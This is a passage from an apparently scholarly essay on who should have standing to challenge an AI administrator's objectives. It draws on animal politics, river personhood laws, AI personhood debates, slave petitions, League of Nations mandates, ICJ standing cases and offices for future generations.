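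The inability to bear duties seems a poor reason to deny standing. It may be a reason to deny a vote on the objective, since those who vote on a plan normally have to live under it and help pay for it. A strict duty test might also give standing to an AI program that can follow rules and pay fines from an account but cannot suffer, while denying it to an elephant, which can suffer.

### Animals as citizens, neighbours and constituents

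The Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that animals' political status should depend on their relationships with human societies rather than their intelligence. Dogs, cattle and other domesticated animals should count as citizens because they depend on a society that bred them to live in it. People who know them well would interpret their preferences. Wild animals would count as sovereign communities with a claim to their own territory. Animals such as pigeons and rats, which live among us without being tame, would be something like resident foreigners, with a right to stay but fewer claims to assistance than citizens do.

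On this view, the cattle grazing in the valley are members of the public whose good the dam administrator should serve. The trout are closer to the farmers across the border. They have no claim to help set the country's aims, but the country may not take their home just because it would gain more than they would lose. An objective that only added up everyone's gains and losses would therefore be wrong even if it valued the trout's losses correctly.

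The British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane objects to sorting animals in this way. He doubts that separate territories can protect either wild animals or people, because they share so much of the same rivers, fields and air. In *Sentientist Politics* (2018), he argues that all creatures that can feel have equal moral worth, and that legislatures should include representatives whose only job is to speak for animals. Small deliberative panels of ordinary citizens would help choose these representatives and hold them to account.

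Cochrane's representatives could vote on the objective and argue in public about the weight it gives to fish, which no lawyer for Happy could do. But the animals they represent could not dismiss them, and a few seats would not stop a dam that most other members wanted. Under Donaldson and Kymlicka's approach, the trout would have more protection in this case, provided somebody could enforce their territorial claim.

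### New Zealand's river guardians

Rivers have gained more in law than animals. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 settled a long dispute between the Crown and the Māori tribes of the Whanganui River. It makes the river, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people share the office of Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's human face. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other.

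The guardians can go to court in the river's name, as directors can for a company, and take part in planning decisions that affect it. Officials who exercise certain powers over the river must recognise its status and the values listed in the Act, but the guardians have no veto. The Act gave the river the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned, but not the water, and it preserved existing permits. A hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters under permits that run until 2039.

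There seems to be no reported case of the guardians suing to stop a project. The Act has probably had more effect on how councils and developers consult the tribes before starting work. It also created a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health, and a group of tribes, councils, businesses and conservationists to write a strategy for the river. Officials must have particular regard to that strategy when making decisions about the river. This gives the river's representatives some influence over the government's objectives before anyone proposes a project such as a dam.

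*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that when a river is granted legal personhood, the legal person is strictly an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself. A parliament could abolish that organisation without affecting the river. This arrangement may be an advantage, because New Zealand didn't have to settle whether a river has interests or can bear duties before giving somebody the right to act for it.

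A guardian who speaks for the river does not speak for every creature in it. Trout, for example, are an introduced species in New Zealand and eat native fish, so a river's guardian might want fewer of them, even though a guardian for the trout presumably would not.

### Spain's lagoon

The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon in south-eastern Spain. Fertiliser from nearby farms fed blooms of algae, the water lost its oxygen, and large numbers of dead fish washed ashore in 2019 and 2021. More than 600,000 people signed a petition that brought a bill before parliament. The resulting 2022 law gives the lagoon and its basin the right to exist, to develop naturally, and to be protected and restored.

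Three bodies share the guardianship. A committee of representatives has six members from the national and regional governments and seven citizens, who at first came from the group behind the petition. A monitoring commission includes people from the surrounding towns and from interests such as farming, fishing and conservation. Universities and research institutes propose the members of a scientific committee.

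The law also lets any person or organisation bring a case in the lagoon's name, and a successful claimant recovers the costs. The law does not require claimants to be citizens, unlike the Philippine rule on suing for unborn generations. Any act of a public authority that violates this law is invalid, so a challenger could in principle ask a judge to annul an irrigation plan as well as a single permit.

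The results so far are mainly legal. In November 2024, a divided Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the law by Vox, a right-wing party. The government issued detailed rules for the guardianship bodies only in February 2025, so it is too early to credit those bodies with cleaner water.

Suppose the Spanish government used an AI administrator to plan water projects, with an objective that gave no weight to harm in lagoons. A challenger could argue that the objective was invalid wherever it governed the Mar Menor, and the judge could test it against the rights listed in the law. This challenge would probably be stronger than any that New Zealand's guardians could bring. But even if the challenger won, the administrator could continue to give no weight to harm in Spain's other lagoons, and parliament could repeal the law.

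### AI systems without feelings

A river's guardian can point to dead fish as evidence of harm, but an AI system's claim to standing may have no comparable evidence to support it. Alexander and colleagues report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the legal status of AI systems treats them as objects. Most philosophers who would change this think an AI system's status should depend on whether it is sentient.

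In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that the state could have to answer an AI system's claims without first checking whether the system had an inner life. They draw on the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought that two abilities make someone a full and equal member of society for the purposes of justice: a sense of justice, which means being able to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could have both abilities without feeling anything, and that it would then be, in Rawls's phrase, a "self-authenticating" source of valid claims.

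They have several reasons for not adding sentience to the list. Nobody can prove their own sentience to every reasonable sceptic, so an AI system would face a test that humans never have to pass. A government that examined its citizens' inner lives before letting them vote would insult them, even if nearly all of them passed. And people have often excluded others for supposedly lacking some hidden quality, whatever their behaviour suggested.

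Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think today's systems qualify. Language models reason well about ethics but act on that reasoning too inconsistently to qualify, and the necessary abilities will probably appear only if someone deliberately builds them. Artificial persons would not have the same rights as humans, because they would need different things. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether anyone ought to create such persons.

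Sentientists reply that a complaint has to protect somebody. The farmers' lives get worse if they lose their case, but nobody is worse off if a program without feelings loses, however well it argued. Lazar once thought that the prospect of artificial persons gave reason to abandon Rawls's account. He and Howells-Whitaker now answer that a person's welfare matters because an autonomous agent has chosen it, and that feelings are not what makes someone a person.

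Their case against a sentience test is persuasive as a warning about how a state might use one, but less convincing as proof that a system without feelings has anything at stake. They would also attribute the two abilities on the basis of behaviour, which AI companies are very good at shaping through training. A firm that wanted its product to have standing could train it to display a steady sense of justice and a deep attachment to a goal, such as building dams.

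Since 2022, a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law extends to plants, weather and astronomical objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property.

Laws that deny legal personhood to both animals and AI systems would stop a company from avoiding blame for harm by calling its software a separate person. They also treat elephants and chatbots alike, though the evidence that elephants suffer is far stronger. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute if the evidence changes, but the beings it excludes can't ask the legislature to do so.

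### Copies and claims

Even if an AI system clearly deserved standing, a government would have to know how many claimants it was. One person, one vote relies on persons being easy to count, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that such a system might split into any number of identical copies, merge them again, or restore an earlier version of itself.

Suppose 950,000 citizens, 50,000 farmers and every running copy of a qualifying AI system may each vote on the dam administrator's objective. A construction company that runs 1,000,001 copies can outvote all the humans. The power to suspend a decision is even easier to abuse. If each claimant may delay the dam by one month, a rival company with 1,000 copies can delay it by 83 years. At a 3% discount rate, the citizens' gain of 100 would then be worth less than 9.

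A government could count claims in other ways, but an operator could get round most of them:

| Rule | What 1,000 copies gain | How an operator could get more |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per copy | 1,000 claims | run more copies |
| One claim per model | one claim | alter each copy slightly |
| One claim per operator | one claim | set up more companies |
| One answer per distinct argument | one answer | think of new arguments |

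Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think Rawls's two abilities have to last over time, so a copy that runs for a few minutes is probably not a person. That requirement would exclude many copies switched on for an afternoon, but a rich operator could meet it by keeping them running for years.

Companies already raise a milder form of the problem of multiplying claimants, since one investor can own fifty of them. Most states handle this by letting companies sue but not vote. If every trout had a claim, a hatchery could also add a million claimants by releasing more fish. This is a good reason to give the river one guardian, however many fish it holds.

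The last rule in the table works best for complaints, reasons and reviews, and can't be used for votes, which are decided by counting. If 1,000 copies object that the discount rate is too high, one reply can answer them all, and a good objection counts as much from one copy as from 1,000. An operator who thinks of a new argument at least gives the reviewers something to consider, though software can produce weak arguments faster than officials can read them.

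It also helps with the opposite danger, which is that whoever pays for the computers decides which copies keep running. An operator may run a million copies of a system that agrees with it but only one copy of a system that has a grievance against it, and can switch that copy off before it files a challenge.

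## What reform by people without standing shows

Slaveholders and colonial governments could also block complaints before they reached anyone who might act on them. Some of the people they ruled still changed how they were governed, by petitioning, suing, running away or rebelling. If moral change often starts with people who have no recognized right to object, that seems a good reason to let outsiders challenge an AI administrator's objective, but it might also suggest that outsiders can bring about change without standing.

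### Why power might distort moral judgement

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has tried to explain why such people matter to moral change, mainly by studying the abolition of slavery. In lectures and papers from 2014 onwards, she argues roughly as follows:

1. People with power over others can make demands of them and ignore the demands they make in return.
2. They therefore easily mistake what suits them for what they are owed.
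3. Talking it over among themselves does little to correct the mistake, because they share the same interest.
4. When the people under them petition, sue, strike or resist, the powerful have to respond, and they find it harder to deny that these are people who can make claims.
5. If a society changes its mind because it has corrected a known bias, its new view is probably better than its old one.

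The last step lets Anderson call abolition progress without proving a complete moral theory. Similarly, a shopkeeper who finds that her scales always err in her favour can improve them without knowing what a fair price is.

Excluded people have interests and make mistakes too. American women campaigned for a ban on alcohol long before most of them could vote, and the country adopted one in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Anderson's argument requires only that the excluded know things the powerful don't and have a reason to bring them up, not that they be right. That is a stronger reason to make a government answer their challenges than to let them rewrite its aims.

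### Enslaved people before courts and legislatures

James Somerset got a hearing in England because other people asked for one. Charles Stewart, a customs official, had bought him in Virginia and brought him to London. When Somerset left him, Stewart had him seized and chained on a ship bound for Jamaica. Somerset's three godparents applied for habeas corpus, and in June 1772 Lord Mansfield ordered his release. Mansfield reasoned that slavery was so "odious" that only a law expressly permitting it could support it, and England had no such law. The ruling stopped masters from forcing people out of the country, but it did not help those on the sugar plantations, where slavery lasted until the 1830s.

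In January 1773, enslaved people in Massachusetts petitioned the colony's governor and legislature. A man named Felix signed for "many Slaves". PBS's *Felix's petition* says the petitioners made no specific proposals because they thought it would be "impudent, if not presumptuous". According to Stanton (2024), in *Transcripts from the “Freedom Petitioners’” Campaign*, the House of Representatives had the petition read on 28 January.

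By April, Felix Holbrook and three others were bolder. In a letter quoted in When and Where in Boston's *Freedom Petitioners bring suit in the General Court*, they told colonists then resisting British rule, "We expect great things from men who have made such a noble stand". The legislature still did nothing. By 1777, the campaign had produced four petitions and a memorial. In response, Stanton writes, representatives proposed two bills, and the legislature addressed a letter endorsing abolition to the Continental Congress, the assembly of the rebelling colonies.

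Lawsuits, rather than any of this, ended slavery in Massachusetts. The state's 1780 constitution declared that all men are born free and equal, and Elizabeth Freeman and Quock Walker relied on that principle in cases they won between 1781 and 1783. The 1790 census recorded no slaves in the state.

These petitioners could not vote, but they had some standing. Massachusetts courts allowed enslaved people to sue, and the legislature received their petitions, though it did not have to act on them. Their success is therefore better evidence that limited standing can help than that people can succeed without any. Massachusetts was also a fairly easy case, since only about 2% of its people were Black and its economy didn't depend on slavery.

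The federal government depended far more on slaveholders' support. In one year of the 1830s abolitionists sent Congress 130,000 petitions, according to the US Capitol exhibit *Gag Rule*, and many of the signatures came from women, who could not vote either. In May 1836 the House voted 117 to 68 to set aside every petition about slavery without printing, reading or debating it. The House renewed this "gag rule" in each Congress and in 1840 began refusing to accept antislavery petitions at all, according to DocsTeach's *The "Gag Rule" Resolution*. The rule silenced enslaved people and also the citizens who spoke for them.

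John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, spent years fighting the gag rule. In February 1837 he told the House he had a petition from 22 people who said they were slaves, and asked whether the rule covered it. The question caused an uproar. John Patton of Virginia proposed a resolution that the House could not receive such a petition without "endangering the integrity of the Union", according to NewseumED's *Virginia Rep. John M. Patton*. Five days after Adams spoke, the House resolved by 162 votes to 18 that slaves had no right to petition.

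Adams later explained in *John Quincy Adams to the Inhabitants of the 12th Congressional District* that he suspected a master had written the petition and persuaded his slaves to sign it. The petition begged northern members to stop asking for the slaves' emancipation. Adams still thought the House should receive it, since he held that everyone, slave or free, could petition, even if Congress meant to do nothing in reply.

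The House repealed the gag rule in 1844. Petitioners could again get a hearing, but slavery survived for another 21 years.

### Dred Scott

In 1857 the US Supreme Court denied standing to a class of people. Dred Scott, who was enslaved in Missouri, sued for his freedom because he had lived for years with his master in places where slavery was illegal. To bring the case in federal court, he had to be a citizen of one state suing a citizen of another. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that no Black person whose ancestors had come to America as slaves, enslaved or free, could be a citizen in this sense.

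Taney relied largely on history. He found that the laws of the founding period treated Black people as inferior, and concluded that the people who wrote the Constitution had not meant to include them. He thus used past exclusion as evidence that exclusion was correct. Even if history was the right test, his reading of it was incomplete. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in his dissent that free Black men had been able to vote in five of the states that ratified the Constitution.

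The Court also ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. Curtis objected that judges who had found that Scott could not sue had no authority to decide anything else in his case. The Court had decided a question about the country's aims in a lawsuit whose only Black parties it refused to recognise. A new owner freed Scott two months later. The people Taney had excluded became citizens only after a civil war in which perhaps 700,000 people died.

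### Petitions to the League of Nations

Enslaved people fought laws that gave their interests little or no weight. In the League of Nations mandates, the written objective did count the inhabitants' interests, but they had very little power to challenge it or how their rulers applied it. The mandates were created after the First World War, when the victorious powers divided Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire among themselves, to govern on the League's behalf. The League's founding treaty called the inhabitants' well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization", and many mandates required the governing power to promote that well-being "to the utmost".

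The League's Permanent Mandates Commission, a group of appointed experts, reviewed the governing powers' annual reports. Under rules adopted in 1923, inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. People elsewhere could write to the commission's chairman. The commission would not consider petitions that disputed the mandate itself.

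When New Zealand governed Western Samoa, for example, Samoans formed a movement called the Mau to demand a say in their own government. The Evening Post's *Samoan Petition* (1928) reported that the League received their petition in 1928, which the New Zealand government had forwarded. Others also wrote to the League, including an anti-slavery society in London. O. F. Nelson, a Mau leader whom New Zealand had exiled, travelled to Geneva to speak. In *Samoa at Geneva*, he says he held a power of attorney from the Samoan people.

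The Australian Press Association's *Samoan Complaints*, a news report of the time, said that Nelson had "no standing" to be heard. It also said that General George Richardson, who had just finished running Samoa, was expected to attend when the commission examined New Zealand's report. Nelson complained that the commission refused to let him defend his character or support his petition.

He also argued that annexation would at least have given Samoans the rights of citizens, whereas a mandate put them in an "anomalous position". A government can promise to act for people's good yet give them fewer ways to object than its own citizens have.

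The commission had suggested hearing some petitioners in person. Britain and France, which both had permanent seats on the League's Council, resisted, and the Council did not approve the idea. Australia, itself a governing power, told the Council in 1927 that it was not aware that sending petitions through the governing power obstructed anyone, as *League Mandates* reported.

When Arabs in Palestine asked for parliamentary government, William Rappard, a Swiss member of the commission, advised that the form of government was Britain's choice. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Find Arab Demand for Parliamentary Government Against Mandate* reports his view that the commission should not criticise a regime unless it broke the League's treaty or the mandate. Rappard added that a free democratic government would breach the mandate because Britain would lose its powers. The commission approved his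 report except for this last explanation, which it found superfluous. Petitioners could complain that Britain had governed badly, but could not ask the commission for self-government.

*The Guardians* (2015), Susan Pedersen's standard history of the League of Nations' mandate system, finds that petitioners seldom won what they asked for. But governments had to defend their conduct in public, and petitioners learned to use the League's own promises against them. A complaint can be useful even when it is rejected. That was little help to the Samoans in the short run. In December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession, killing at least eight people, and Western Samoa did not become independent until 1962.

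### Suing for people who cannot sue

South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under another League mandate, and extended apartheid to it. Only states can sue in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, so the territory's inhabitants could not. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa there for breaking the terms of the mandate.

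The International Court of Justice (1966) dismissed the case because neither country had a legal right or interest of its own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The court held that a League member could sue over clauses that protected its own interests, such as those concerning its missionaries. Individual members could not sue over the clauses on the inhabitants' welfare, which the court called the "conduct" provisions, because these were matters for the League's own organs.

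By then the League no longer existed. The judges acknowledged that perhaps nobody could now enforce the mandate, but held that if certain rights did not exist, "the consequences of this must be accepted." They thought inventing a right to avoid those consequences would be making law. They also rejected the idea that any member of a community could sue in the public interest, because international law did not then recognise such a right.

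The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case (International Court of Justice, *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966*, 1966). Sir Louis Mbanefo, who dissented, thought a general interest in the proper running of the mandate was enough (*Dissenting Opinion of Sir Louis Mbanefo*). Three months later the UN General Assembly declared the mandate over, but South Africa stayed, and Namibia became independent only in 1990.

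The court reasoned differently when Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over its army's attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority that Myanmar largely denies citizenship. Myanmar argued that only a state injured by the attacks could sue, and that Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees, was the natural state to do so. But Bangladesh had not accepted the court's power to hear disputes under the Genocide Convention.

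The International Court of Justice (2022) ruled that all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may sue another, even if it has no special interest and none of the victims are its nationals. The court reasoned that victims are often nationals of the accused state, so if a special interest were required, "in many situations no State would be in a position to make a claim." The court had accepted a similar gap in 1966, but in 2022 it treated the gap as a reason not to require a special interest. The rulings differ partly because they interpret different texts, and the Genocide Convention creates duties that each party owes to all the others.

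On 19 November 2026 the court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the court allowed Gambia to seek reparations for Rohingya victims and ordered Myanmar to provide them, including by letting refugees return safely. Myanmar must report on what it has done within two years, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). But the court depends on the Security Council to enforce its judgments, and the Council has never used that power. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees are still in Bangladesh, according to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules*.

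This case suggests a way to help the farmers downstream of the dam if their own ministry has traded their water for gas. Countries could sign a treaty that requires each state's AI administrator to count foreign losses and allows any member to enforce it. Another member could then challenge the objective without showing that the dam had harmed it. The farmers would still need a country willing to act for them, and states would probably sign such a treaty less readily than one against genocide.

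### What a system would learn from the record

A government might train an AI administrator on its past decisions to avoid choosing the weights by hand. If it has always built dams that benefited citizens, regardless of the harm to foreigners, the weight on foreign losses that best fits those decisions is zero. Past exclusion would then justify continued exclusion, much as it did in Taney's reasoning. The system would also predict the next minister's decision accurately, and its operators might take that as proof that it works.

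Records of complaints can mislead a system even if its designers want it to count everyone equally. In a hypothetical case, a project does equal harm to 1,000 citizens and 1,000 foreigners. One citizen in ten complains, but foreigners have to complain through the ministry that built the project, and only one in a hundred manages to. The record holds 100 complaints from citizens and 10 from foreigners. A system that judged harm by counting complaints would give the foreigners a tenth of the weight it gave the citizens. In the dam example, cutting the farmers' weight that far was enough to get the dam built at a 3% discount rate.

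If foreigners could not complain at all, the system would find no sign of harm to them. The gag rule had a similar effect on Congress, since it kept antislavery petitions from being debated or printed. A legislator who relied on printed papers and committee reports would have had a poor idea of how many people objected to slavery.

Designers can correct for this if they know who is missing. They might adjust for the difference in complaint rates, or include what citizens say on behalf of outsiders. Another possible correction is extrapolated volition, which would follow what people would want after long reflection, but Anderson's argument gives a reason to doubt it if the only people reflecting are those who benefit. An objective learned from people with standing will probably inherit their exclusions unless somebody looks for them.

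### What changed when people gained the vote

Two studies by economists measure what governments did differently after they let more people vote. Grant Miller (2008) studied women's suffrage in the United States. Some states gave women the vote at different times before a constitutional amendment extended it to the rest in 1920, so he could compare changes in states that had just done so with changes in other states over the same years. For example, if child deaths fell by 20% in states that had just given women the vote and by 10% elsewhere, he would attribute the difference to suffrage.

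He found that suffrage reduced child mortality by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Legislators' votes shifted within about a year, and local spending on public health rose by roughly 35%. Much of the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent, which makes a general improvement in health a less likely explanation. But states that adopted suffrage may also have been turning towards other reforms at the same time, and no statistical method can completely rule that out.

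Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington (2014) studied the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which ended the literacy tests that southern officials had used to keep Black citizens from voting. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations in southern states that had and hadn't used the tests. In the states that had used them, turnout and state funding both rose more in counties with more Black residents. A 10% rise in turnout was associated with a rise of about 10% in state funding.

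Their figures show which counties received money, not which residents benefited. They used total turnout because no better measure of Black voting was available. School desegregation was changing the same counties in the same years, though comparing them with similar counties in other southern states partly addresses this problem.

In both cases, a system trained on earlier budgets would have learned to spend too little, either on children's health or on counties where most residents could not vote. It would have had no basis for treating either pattern as a mistake.

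But the studies measured the effects of voting, and voters can remove a politician. A right to complain or to force a review gives officials much less to fear, so its effects may be far smaller. Neither study shows how much the farmers would gain from standing without a vote.

In Grant Miller's study, the children whose lives were saved could not vote before or after the reform. They benefited because the state gave the vote to adults who, on average, cared more about their welfare, and because politicians expected those adults to vote accordingly. Changing who may challenge an objective might similarly help those who can never challenge it.

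### Insiders, failures and other routes

People with power have also led reforms. Adams was a former president, and the members of Parliament who abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833 had never been enslaved. Parliament had also passed a law in 1822 against cruelty to cattle, which could not petition for it themselves.

The Act of 1833 nevertheless had a fault that Anderson's argument would lead us to expect. Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. It also required most of those people to keep working for their former masters, largely without pay, for up to six years, though it ended this arrangement early, in 1838. The insiders had come to see that slavery was wrong, but they still counted only the owners' losses. Enslaved people had also influenced the debate from outside. Their huge revolt in Jamaica,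 which began in December 1831, had convinced many in Britain that slavery could not continue safely.

It is hard to say whether members of parliament learned something from that revolt or only feared another. If fear explains abolition, the episode shows that resistance can force a change, but not that it corrects moral mistakes.

The cases are also a biased sample. Historians write more about movements that won, and we describe a change as moral progress partly because the winners persuaded later generations. To find out how often challenges by excluded people improve things, we would need a list that included the failures. The League's petition files come closer to such a list than the famous cases, and most of those petitions failed. The petitioners may still have been right, since they had to appeal to a body that wouldn't consider their main demand. Their failure suggests that a complaints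 procedure achieves little if its operators decide what people may complain about.

Much has changed without standing, which is perhaps the most awkward fact for its supporters. Samoans won independence although the commission would not hear Nelson. American slavery ended through war, during which hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union side and about 180,000 Black men fought for it. But the suffering these routes involved is part of the case for a better one. They also worked partly because governments needed the people they mistreated as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. The dam administrator doesn't depend on the farmers across the border for anything, so they can't strike against it. Automation may also remove some officials who would once have refused an order or leaked a document to a newspaper.

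The historical argument is most convincing for people whose position is similar to the petitioners'. Foreign residents who live under a system but have no vote are the closest match, and the farmers are nearly as close. Both groups can say what the system does to them and have no reason to flatter its operators.

The suspicion of bias extends easily to decisions about animals and people not yet born, and may even be stronger there, because everyone who sets the discount rate is alive now and every voter on a river's future is human. The remedy does not extend to them, because a proxy belongs to the same privileged group and can't supply first-hand knowledge. When Adams suspected that the 22 people's petition expressed their master's wishes, the House could have sent someone to ask them, but nobody can ask fish whether they agree with a petition in their name.

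## How well proxies have served future people and other absent groups

We can judge proxies for future people and animals by what they have achieved, since we can't ask those they represent. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each had a public officer for future generations with more power than most such officers. Researchers have also asked people to play the part of future generations and, more recently, tried software as a proxy.

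### Three offices for future generations

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Under the law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), committee chairs had to invite the commissioner to debates on any bill he thought important for future generations, and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. The bill then went to the full parliament with a summary of his opinion attached. He could also demand documents from ministries and state companies, though a minister could withhold them for reasons such as national security.

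Shlomo Shoham, a former judge and the only person to serve as the Knesset's commissioner for future generations, could comment on a bill's aims but not block it. But a government in a hurry might change a bill to avoid a delay, and the commission's procedure allowed for this. If he and the committee agreed on changes in advance, he didn't have to submit an opinion. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that he had an informal veto, which seems too strong. Shoham said that delaying a bill risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). He rarely used this power, and then only informally.

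One of his causes was regulating development and conservation on the Mediterranean coast. The Knesset passed a coastal protection law in 2004, but environmental groups had campaigned for one for years, so it is hard to say how much he contributed to its passage.

The law allowed the commissioner to be dismissed only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, but it did not protect the office itself. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development quotes a later paper by the Knesset's research centre, which attributes this to the cost and to members' feeling that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

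Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as its commissioner for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints about threats to the environment, and he could demand that a polluter stop, go to court if it refused, and ask the authorities to suspend a permit. In one case he opposed a straw-burning power station in the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site. The developer never built it, though local winemakers had fought the plan too.

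These powers were stronger than Shoham's, but they applied only to particular acts. Fülöp's power over the aims of a law or a national plan was limited to giving an opinion. In January 2012, a new constitution replaced his office with a deputy to a single ombudsman for fundamental rights. The deputy can propose that the ombudsman open an inquiry or go to the Constitutional Court, but the ombudsman decides whether to do so.

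The Welsh commissioner comes closest to being able to challenge objectives. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives that serve seven long-term goals. One goal is a "globally responsible" Wales, so the commissioner can raise harm to foreigners as well as to future people. Under section 20, the commissioner can review how a body takes the long term into account, and the body must publish a reply and give reasons for any recommendation it rejects. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used this power twice, once to examine how nine public bodies bought goods and services and once to examine how the Welsh Government worked.

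In her best-known success, she opposed a planned £1.4 billion motorway near Newport without using a section 20 review. She argued that the road was incompatible with the Act and that the money would do more good in public transport. A planning inspector recommended the road, but First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in June 2019 because of its cost and the damage it would do to wetlands. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues report in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* that he publicly confirmed the Act had been instrumental in his decision. Cost alone might have stopped the road. National transport policy later stopped treating new roads as the default option, which may matter more than the rejection of this road because it changed one of the government's aims.

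| Office | Strongest power | What it could do about the dam | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001–06 | delay a committee's debate | hold up a bill that set the 3% discount rate | no successor |
| Hungary, 2008–11 | go to court and seek a suspension | fight the dam's permit | reduced to a deputy |
| Wales, since 2015 | review a public body, which must reply | make the ministry defend its 3% rate in public | still operating |

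A committee of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, reviewed the Act in 2026. Averchenkova and colleagues, drawing on that review and their own interviews, credit the commissioner with influencing several policies but warn that the Act's effects are difficult to separate from those of other causes. They interviewed only seven people, some of whom had worked in or with such offices and had reason to think well of them. Even so, one person close to the commissioner's work admitted that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

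### Did stronger powers lead to abolition?

The two officers who could delay official decisions lost their separate offices within about five years, while the Welsh office, which can only require public bodies to respond, still exists after ten years. A designer might conclude that politicians will get rid of any proxy who can obstruct them.

The Israeli case partly supports this, because members complained about the commission's authority, though also about its cost. The Hungarian case offers much weaker support. The governing party had two-thirds of the seats in parliament and was restructuring much of the state. Its new constitution merged or replaced all four parliamentary ombudsmen, including the one for minorities, who had no power to delay a factory. Fülöp's powers may have made him enemies, but the reform would probably have included his office anyway.

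Three cases are too few to show whether stronger powers make an office more likely to close. If two of the three offices closed for reasons unrelated to their powers, the weakest would still be the survivor one time in three by chance. Weak bodies close too. The UK's Sustainable Development Commission, which could advise and scrutinise but not delay anything, lost its funding in 2011.

The pattern also depends on how we measure power. In a 2024 comparison of proxies for future generations, Rose counted the Welsh commissioner as the only one then operating with hard powers, because public bodies have to respond to section 20 recommendations. By that measure, the strongest existing office has lasted quite well. In a comparison published in 2023, von Knebel judged the Welsh office the best overall, but longevity was one of the criteria, so the ranking can't show that modest powers help an office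 survive.

People who know the Welsh office give other reasons for its survival. The government consulted the public widely before the Act, and one of these people called it "a people's act" that would be difficult to reverse. Several would like the commissioner to be able to start legal challenges, and two thought the May 2026 election could be a turning point in political support for the office. If the commissioner gains that power and the office survives, that would be evidence against the theory that giving such offices power leads to their abolition.

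It was also often unclear whom such offices served. Fodor (2013), in *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, found that four national offices had no precise definition of future generations. The Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* (2021), a bill by five members to revive the Israeli commission, defined them as people not yet born who will belong to the state's population. The bill did not pass. Its definition is clear, but in the dam example it would cover Maya and leave out the grandchildren of the farmers across the border.

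### Newer promises

World leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations in September 2024. It isn't binding and gives nobody standing, though governments agreed to review progress during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The EU has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness since 2024 and has now launched a strategy on it, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026). However, the commissioner belongs to the EU's executive, so he would be challenging his own colleagues. For Scotland, Averchenkova and colleagues list only a research body, the parliament's Futures Forum. Sarah Boyack, a member of that parliament, introduced a bill in 2025 to create a commissioner.

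More than 75% of people surveyed in Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States supported institutions for future generations. The Netherlands has a self-appointed ombudsperson for future generations. He has no legal powers, but nobody can abolish his post by withholding public money.

### Asking people to speak for the future

Experiments can isolate the effect of a proxy better than the history of these offices can. In 2017, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues in Japan had groups of three choose between a larger payment that left less money for later groups and a smaller payment that didn't. In some groups, they asked one member to speak for the later groups. About 60% of these groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 28% of the others.

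That is a large effect for a proxy with no veto and no extra vote. But the experiment made the proxy's job unusually easy, because everyone knew what the later groups would want (more money) and exactly how much each choice would cost them. The proxy only had to stop the others from neglecting those interests. A proxy for people who will live near the dam in 100 years also has to judge what their interests will be and how each choice will affect them. The amounts of money in the experiment were also small, so the result may not hold for a dam that is expected to bring a town hundreds of jobs.

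*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested letters meant to appeal to parents' feelings. The researchers randomly assigned American parents to read a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from either a stranger or their own child in 2050. Each version described one future with strong climate policies and one without. Among the 1,654 parents who read both parts, the letters increased empathic concern for future generations.

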